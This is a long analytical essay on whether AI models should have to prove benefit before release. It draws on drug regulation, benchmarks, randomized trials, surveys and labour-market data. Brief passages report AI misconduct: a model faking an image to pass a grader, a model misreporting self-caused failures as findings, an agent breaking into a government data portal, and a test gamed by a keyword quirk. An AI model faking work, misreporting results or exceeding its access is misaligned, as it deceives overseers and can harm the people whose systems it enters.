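Some parents brought thalidomide into the United States from abroad, and software crosses borders much more easily. The Commerce Department was able to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 because customers reached them through computers the company controlled. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. But no government can recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

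Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters far more for frontier AI than for drugs, because the risks can spread across borders. They also note that countries don't always compete by lowering their standards. European drug regulators, who once asked for less evidence than the FDA, moved toward the American approach.

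If other countries don't adopt the same rule, that probably does less damage to a benefit requirement than to a safety rule. A dangerous model can hurt people across the world who never used it, while an unproven foreign tutor mostly wastes its users' time. A school district required to buy a proven product would still have to do so. But families might switch to a free foreign tutor while an American one waited for its trial. They would then risk using a worthless product anyway, and the American developer would lose them as customers.

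### Benefit tests for radiation and genes

The law also requires a benefit in a few fields outside medicine. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations shape national laws worldwide, holds that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm, a principle it calls "justification." Dose limits are a separate requirement, so even a tiny exposure is unacceptable if it serves no purpose. The principle makes sense because radiation experts assume, as a precaution, that every dose carries some risk.

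European Union law requires governments to justify each new type of practice involving radiation before anyone adopts it, and prohibits adding radioactive substances to food or cosmetics. American rules let people own, without a license, some products that glow with radioactive material, but they exclude toys, adornments and anything mainly frivolous.

Products with a serious purpose seem easier to justify. In 2010 the British government decided that two nuclear reactor designs were justified, mainly because they would provide secure, low-carbon electricity. The government relied on forecasts and arguments, since nobody could run a controlled trial of a reactor's value to society. The decision applied to each design, so later plants of the same design did not need a new decision.

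In medicine, someone must also justify each scan, and this part of the system works less well. In 2009 Heli Oikarinen and colleagues judged that about 30 percent of a sample of CT scans of young Finnish patients were unjustified.

Justification suggests that a government could judge AI by type of use instead of product by product. But it depends on the assumption that every exposure carries some risk, which the benefit has to outweigh, and few people would assume that about a program that corrects grammar.

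Under Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, the authorities may approve the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether it will benefit society and promote sustainable development. Under the Act's regulations, they consider whether there is a need for the product, whether it helps solve a social problem, and whether it is significantly better than similar products already on sale, a test the FDA doesn't apply to drugs.

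By 2023 Norway had allowed the sale of genetically modified cut carnations but no genetically modified food. Carnations in unusual colors don't meet an urgent need, so officials apparently didn't demand much benefit from a product with so little risk. The benefit clause may have helped keep the food out, but Norwegian farmers, shops and consumers were also hostile to such food, which gave companies little reason to apply. A clause as open-ended as Norway's would also leave an AI developer guessing what evidence to collect, while a drug company can discuss its endpoint with the FDA before the trial begins.

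## Benchmarks and randomized trials of AI's benefit

If AI developers had to prove benefit before release, they would probably want to submit benchmark scores, which they can produce in days, while drug companies spend years on the trials they submit to the FDA. The scores would be surrogate endpoints, so their value would depend on how well they predict outcomes for the model's users.

### Tests built from paid work

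Many older benchmarks consist of exam questions. Some newer ones use work that people are paid to do, which brings them closer to measuring benefit. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. Another expert in the same occupation compares unlabeled work by a model and a human, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

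The best model scored 47.6 percent in the 2025 paper. By February 2026 the top score was 74 percent, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

These scores depend on the graders' taste as well as correctness. Two human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model because Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

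The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much harder. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Graders compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. The best AI agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025.

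In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported 16.1 percent that month. The American export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models probably explain the difference. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Since 35 of 218 projects is 16.1 percent and 38 of 240 is 15.8 percent, the testers may have finished the rest once access returned.

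Some of the increase since 2025 came from more favorable test conditions. The testers gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. They also allowed $150 of computing per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed more than 94 percent of the time, but chance alone could produce agreement that high. Two graders who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time, because they would both fail nearly everything.

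Human grading is slow and expensive, so the center also built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its pass rate matched the human graders' 3.3 percent. But the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3 and 8.3 percent, respectively. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator, and a grader had to open the 3D model to notice. If a regulator accepted automated grades, it could approve a model for being better at fooling the automated judge.

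### From a score to a benefit

Suppose a worker gives a seven-hour task to a model, spends an hour checking the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. If the model succeeds 47.6 percent of the time, she spends an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours. If it succeeds 74 percent of the time, she spends 2.8 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues use a more detailed version of this calculation and conclude that models could save experts time and money.

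The same calculation gives a much smaller saving for the Remote Labor Index. With a success rate of 15.8 percent and one hour of checking, a project that takes 11.5 hours would take 10.7 on average. If checking took two hours, the worker would finish sooner without the model. The calculation also assumes that she catches every failure, including faked work.

Real jobs are messier than either benchmark. GDPval's prompts contain all the context for a task, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. In both tests, the model works from a single set of instructions and nobody can send back a draft for changes. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to correlate with real usefulness, mostly for isolated tasks that a person delegates and checks.

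The choice of tasks also affects what counts as a benefit. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes a 206-task benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, on which GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November. The benchmark covers fields where the firm expects frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection may suit investors, but a regulator would probably care about the benefit to government offices.

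Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran a more realistic test using its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt with no human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees.

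*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work scoring 65 percent still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

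Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's employee standard. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards." Both claims could be true of different tasks, and Epoch is one small employer with its own tastes. A regulator that had only the developer's scores would not have learned about the failures at Epoch.

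Scores also depend heavily on the setup. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that an early draft of OpenAI's launch announcement for its Astra model gave a score of 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar puzzle games. The published page later said 99.99 percent. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal. The benchmark's creator independently measured 99.9 percent with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63 percent with the standard set. A regulator would therefore have to specify the tools, much as a drug label specifies the dose.

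### The case that benchmarks can't validate AI

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, make a more basic objection in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They argue that a test is useful to a regulator only if a causal theory connects its results to untested cases. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometers an hour, Newton's second law implies that it will also protect them at 30. Drug researchers know that weight affects the right dose, so they can choose trial patients of different weights. Nobody has a comparable theory of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.

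In one example, a talking toy has to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes a set of test requests, and the toy handles them all correctly. But every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help," and the toy has learned to refuse anything with that word. If a child asks for bomb instructions without using it, the toy will answer. A bigger benchmark might contain a different accidental pattern. Developers also keep adjusting their models until the models pass, which makes it more likely that a model has learned the quirks of the test.

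This argument is strong for safety, where one rare failure can be a disaster. If a model passes all of n randomly chosen tests, we can be 95 percent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would therefore take about three million tests, and those tests would have to resemble future use, including deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

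The argument is weaker for benefit, because a benefit is usually an average. If researchers randomly give an AI tutor to half of a representative group of pupils, and those pupils do better in the exam, the tutor probably caused the improvement. The researchers can conclude this without knowing how the model works. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without understanding how it helped. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that drugs have unexplained side effects, but reply that drug regulation at least uses the best causal theory available. That theory helps most when a regulator wants to apply a trial's results to people it didn't test, for example from adults to children. For AI, the equivalent is applying results from one model to the next, and the lack of a theory is a serious problem there.

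They propose requiring a human to oversee every high-risk use, however well the model scores on benchmarks, and putting warning labels on all other uses. The oversight requirement assumes that a person working with a model will catch its mistakes, which a randomized trial can test.

### Programmers

The best-known trial of AI assistance came from METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a coding tool called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The endpoint was the time each task took.

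Programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent. They had predicted that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

Those models are long out of date, so the 19 percent figure is weak evidence about current ones. The mistaken belief still matters, because if experts can't tell whether a tool speeds up their own work, customer satisfaction is poor proof of benefit.

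METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither reduction was clearly different from zero. METR thought the figures probably understated the benefit, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. METR considered the results so unreliable that it decided to redesign the experiment.

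Trials of cancer drugs already on sale have a similar difficulty, since patients may not be willing to go without the drug. That is a reason to run trials before release. But a programmer in a trial of an unreleased AI model can already use last year's model, and may not be willing to give that up either.

### Office work

In a 2023 trial described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. On 18 product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated 40 percent better. On a different task, which involved combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

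GPT-4 improved performance on the first set of tasks and hurt it on the other, though both were ordinary consulting work. A developer that tested only the first set could truthfully report a large benefit. The second result also counts against assuming that human oversight is enough, since the people using the model were well-paid professionals who could have rejected its advice.

Saving time on a task may not lead to more or better work overall. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial with 7,137 employees of 66 companies. Half got an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers didn't detect any change in the amount or type of work they did. Whether a regulator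 should count less after-hours work as a benefit depends on what the developer claimed.

### Patients and doctors

Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* summarizes a study of an AI system called MAI-DxO, which the company published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the doctors 47 percent.

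The study measured diagnostic accuracy and involved no patients whose health could improve. It also compared an AI with doctors, but a hospital considering buying the system needs to know what happens when its doctors use it. Still, a 33-point lead on typical emergencies is very large, and it would be surprising if it could not help patients at all.

The conditions doctors work under in these tests matter as much as the tools the model is given. In Microsoft's earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), 21 doctors who weren't allowed to look anything up got about 20 percent of the hard cases right. The cases and the doctors may have differed between the studies, but a regulator would want the comparison group to work as doctors normally do.

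Earlier trials suggest that much of a model's skill can fail to benefit patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median diagnostic score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92 percent, so the doctors apparently didn't know when to follow it.

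In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in invented medical scenarios and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when given the full scenario, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than the comparison group. People often left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. Neither scores on standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

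If a developer had submitted the 95 percent figure as evidence, the figure would have been seriously misleading about the benefit to users. The FDA may accept tests with actors playing patients, and Bean's trial is a good reason for it to insist on tests with real users as well.

Two studies came closer to measuring patients' health. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues gave a therapy chatbot to half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores fell by 6.1 points among users with depression, compared with 2.6 on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is a real benefit if it lasts. But people on the waiting list got nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from having something to talk to. The chatbot was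 also a specialized product that therapists had helped to train, so the result can't be credited to general-purpose models.

Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI assistant and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the assistant. Patients whose clinicians had the assistant didn't report significantly better recoveries. Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so the study would have needed to be much larger to detect a difference.

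All of these trials except Microsoft's used models that developers have since replaced, often several times. A current model may give clearer explanations or prompt patients for details they left out.

### Schools

A Stanford review of AI in education found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect, *Education Week* reported in November 2026. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. So the AI Now Institute's 2024 complaint that evidence of AI's benefits is missing is still largely right about schools.

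One of the best trials, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), directly compared the two uses among nearly 1,000 high school students practicing math in Turkey. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some had only their books.

| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
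| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

(Both rows are relative to the students with only books.)

If the developer had chosen practice scores as its endpoint, it could have won approval for a product that made students worse at math. Even the version with hints, which avoided this harm, didn't raise exam scores.

In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Rose Wang and colleagues gave an AI assistant to human tutors instead of pupils, and it helped a little. The trial included 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

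### How many people a trial needs

Most real benefits are probably modest, and small effects require large trials. The usual rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16 × (variation ÷ effect)²

where n is the number of people in each arm, meaning each of the two groups. The variation is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. The 16 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

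Suppose that an AI tool raises output by 5 percent, and that the output of individual workers typically varies by 50 percent of the average. Then n is 16 × (50 ÷ 5)², or 1,600 people per arm and 3,200 altogether. Testing 20 uses this way, each in its own trial, would take 64,000 people. These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If the tool raised output by only 2.5 percent, for example, each trial would need four times as many people.

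| Trial | People per arm | For 20 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% gain over no AI | 1,600 | 64,000 |
| Same, adjusted for each person's earlier results | 800 | 33,000 |
| Same as the first row, but 40% of the comparison group uses AI anyway | 4,400 | 178,000 |
| Same as the first row, but assigning whole classes of 25 | 5,400 | 218,000 |
| 2% gain over last year's model | 10,000 | 400,000 |

The second row assumes that earlier results predict later ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7. The fourth assumes that differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in pupils' results, since classmates share a teacher. METR could use as few as 16 programmers partly because each of them did some tasks with AI and some without, but its range of 2 to 39 percent was still wide. That design doesn't suit a trial of a tutor, because pupils who learned algebra with the tutor in the first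 half would still know it in the second.

At $500 per participant, a trial of 64,000 people would cost $32 million, which a company that spends more than $100 million on training a model could afford. A startup with one tutoring app would need only 3,200 people, but even $1.6 million might be more than it has. An online product with hundreds of millions of users can easily supply participants, but data on outcomes is usually harder to get. The company can see whether a pupil finished an exercise, but it would have to get exam results from the school.

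A developer that runs 20 trials, each testing a different use, may also get a false positive. If none of the uses has any benefit and each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. A regulator would have to know about all 20 trials to interpret the one that the developer submits.

### What to compare the model with

The FDA usually lets a company compare its drug with a placebo. The equivalent for AI is to compare its users with people who use no AI, but few programmers or students now work that way. Researchers could forbid AI use, as METR did in its trial, but they would lose the people who refuse to work without it. Or they could let the comparison group use AI as they like, which is more realistic but makes the measured effect smaller. If a tool raises output by 5 percent and 40 percent of the comparison group gets the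 same gain from another chatbot, the trial will show a gain of only 3 percent.

Comparing a new model with last year's tests whether the new one is better, rather than whether it helps at all. Suppose that last year's model raises output by 10 percent and the new one by 12. A comparison with no AI needs about 280 people per arm and will probably show that the new model works. A comparison with last year's model needs 10,000 per arm and may well fail to detect the improvement. Approval based only on a comparison with no AI would keep out models that don't help at all, but it would do little to stop a developer from replacing a good model with a slightly worse one.

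Blinding is easier in a trial that compares two models than in one that compares AI with no AI. People know whether they have an AI assistant, and their enthusiasm may affect how hard they work or how they rate the results. If both models use the same chat window, participants may not know which one they have, although regular users may recognize its style. When the comparison group has no AI, researchers can at least choose an endpoint that doesn't depend on opinion, such as an exam, or use graders who don't know who had AI.

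### Carrying evidence over from an older model

A trial of an AI tutor over a school year takes at least nine months, plus time to recruit schools and analyze the data, so the developer may have replaced the model before the results are available.

METR's two trials show how quickly a result can go out of date. In less than a year, its estimate of AI's effect on the same group of programmers went from a 19 percent slowdown to an 18 percent speedup, though with wide margins of error. A regulator that had banned AI coding tools because of the first trial would soon have been keeping a useful product from people. Favorable results probably last longer than unfavorable ones, since new models are usually more capable than old ones. But greater capability isn't always better for the user, because a model that solves more problems gives a pupil more chances to avoid doing them.

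Researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict trial results by running the same trial with several models and checking whether the ones with higher scores did more good. If the link was strong, a regulator could accept a benchmark score for the next model and ask for a full trial only occasionally. The trials with doctors and the public suggest that the link is weak in medicine, at least for older models. Another reason for caution is that the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index matched human graders on the models used to tune it but was wrong by a factor of two or three on the next ones, a kind of failure that Stanovsky and colleagues would expect.

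Evidence about how a product works with people may carry over to later products better than evidence about the model inside it. The two chatbots in the Turkish trial both used GPT-4, but students did much better with the one that gave hints. The developer of a later tutor could reasonably rely on that result after showing that the new tutor teaches the same way. The trial would support a claim that the tutor doesn't harm exam scores, but not that it raises them, since the original didn't.

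## Evidence from AI already in use

Data from people who already use AI can keep up with new releases better than long trials can. They can also show effects that trials miss, such as changes in hiring when thousands of firms adopt AI at once. But these people were not randomly assigned to use AI or go without it, so it is harder to tell what AI caused.

### What people would want for giving it up

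Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss much of what the tools are worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure this consumer surplus. In March 2026 they asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

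If 40 percent of people refuse $50, then 40 percent value a month of AI at more than $50. The refusals at all seven prices trace out a demand curve, and the area under it, up to $500, is the average value per user. The national figure follows in three steps:

- The average user would want $124.50 to give up AI for a month.
- About 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, or 115.33 million people.
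- $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024, when four leading AI companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States.

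Half of users would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, which is far below the average. A minority who want hundreds of dollars account for most of the total, so the total depends heavily on the $500 limit. A curve of the kind the economists fitted, with their reported average and median, implies that a $100 limit would cut the average to just under $40 and the national surplus to about $50 billion. A higher limit would raise both, since 12 percent of people turned down even $500.

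The offers were also hypothetical. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Collis and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of survey with experiments in which people really had to give up Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave a similar check for AI to future work.

Even honest and accurate answers could mislead a regulator. Respondents say how much they would want to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. If each of the 100 applicants competing for ten jobs would want $200 to give up AI while the other 99 kept it, the survey would show $20,000 of value. But if all 100 lost it together, ten would still get jobs, and the group would lose little except the time AI saves. Most of the $20,000 would be compensation for falling behind rivals.

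Dependence can inflate the figure too. Someone who has forgotten how to write a report without AI would want more money to give it up than someone who still can, though AI may have left the first person worse off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for addiction, lost expertise or other side effects, good or bad. The survey also doesn't count harm to others. A student who uses AI to cheat may value it highly, even if the cheating hurts classmates who did their own work.

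The survey also measures the value of all AI tools together, while a benefit requirement would usually delay one new model. During the delay, people could keep using the previous model or a rival's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that many people could switch without losing much. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, although developers kept releasing stronger models, and the total grew only because more people used AI. The $172 billion is a reasonable starting point for estimating what people would lose if chatbots were banned, but it is little help in estimating the loss from holding one model back for six months.

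### Code written and software shipped

Companies often measure programmers' output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

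The researchers estimated how much of this growth AI caused by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes among colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Much of the remaining growth came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once, so either better models or something unrelated to AI may explain it. The estimated gain from AI was about 44 percent in projects started since 2022. In older projects it was 12 percent and not clearly different from zero, which may help explain why METR's first trial, on mature projects, found a slowdown.

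Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to raise their count, as they might when a company counts them. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise.

That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. A low count of reverts can therefore mean that fewer people are looking, much as a low count of drug side effects can mean that nobody is reporting them. He and colleagues rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

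They also regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools. Over nine months, its monthly bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

A pull request is only a step toward software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures several such steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

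| Endpoint | Output with AI, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A developer of a coding model could truthfully claim that it raises output seventeenfold, by 180 percent, or by 30 percent, depending on which measure of output is the endpoint. Lines of code would be a particularly bad endpoint, because worse programs are often longer. The doubling that He and colleagues found was in pull requests, so the company's customers may have received much less than twice as much new software.

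Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with equal weights,

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is human work on the later steps, and both start at 1. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to just 1.26. If this is right, a stronger coding model will do little for finished software until AI also takes over more of the later steps.

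The economists then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. Coding AI would therefore have failed a test whose endpoint was software that people use.

That verdict would be too harsh, because people have limited time for apps, and a better one may replace a worse one without raising total use. New apps also take time to find users, and in the data slow uptake looks the same as low quality. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. Autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026). A regulator would probably do better to ask whether a given company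 delivers working features sooner. That endpoint is closer to what the buyer wants than lines of code, and it is less affected by the rest of the market than downloads are.

### Productivity and jobs

If AI is saving people a lot of work, output per worker should rise across the economy. According to the bank BNP Paribas, US output per worker grew by 2.2 percent a year from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, about double the earlier trend. By the end of that period, it was roughly 3 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate.

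AI can explain only part of that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research estimating that generative AI supports between 1 and 7 percent of work hours. Demirer and colleagues note that most studies of particular tasks find gains of 15 to 50 percent. A 30 percent gain on 7 percent of hours would raise total output by about 2 percent, and the same gain on 1 percent of hours would raise it by 0.3 percent. AI use was also much lower in 2023, when the faster growth began. But this calculation leaves out work that agents do without supervision, which has become more common since then.

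Firms report modest results so far. Genre and Parpais (2026) describe a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees. Two-thirds used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31 percent of those had seen productivity gains. They expected larger gains, and somewhat fewer jobs, over the next three years.

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found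 no widespread job losses.

The researchers describe the employment gap for young workers as a pattern, and don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and allow for rising interest rates. But their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

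French data point in a similar direction. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

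In Canada the case against AI looks weaker. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment had generally grown since late 2022, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI had caused the decline, and that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. *The Weakest Link*, a Canadian study of the youth labor market, found that vacancies had fallen especially sharply in entry-level work such as stocking shelves, which a chatbot can't do. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers had more trouble getting jobs in highly exposed occupations, though people already in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs.

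AI probably explains some of the gap in the United States and France, in my reading an uncertain and perhaps small part.

Even a definite answer wouldn't settle whether AI had passed a test of benefit. An employer that does the same work with fewer trainees saves money and may charge customers less, but the people it didn't hire are worse off. A trial inside the firm would leave out those people. National data include them but can't show which model was responsible or what would have happened without it.

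### Proofs, security flaws and break-ins

Some of a model's benefits go to people who never use it. If AI helps prove a theorem, for example, every mathematician can build on the proof. A survey that asked users how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI would miss most of the proof's value, and no regulator would think to make such a proof a trial endpoint.

Security research provides a more practical example. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that one of its models, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and two years of expert review had missed it. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, before anyone had deployed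 it. The discovery benefited everyone who would have relied on HAWK, most of whom will never know they benefited.

These examples show that a rule could delay benefits nobody had predicted. But they support giving researchers early access more strongly than selling a model to the public without proof of benefit. Anthropic did the HAWK work itself, so a benefit requirement that applied only to sales wouldn't have stopped it.

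The harms are just as hard to add up. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported, but no one can work out how often agents misbehave from only the cases a company discloses. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide, according to Tech Policy Press. A court would still have to test those claims.

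Finding flaws can even cause problems. The Associated Press reported in November that organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on such patching.

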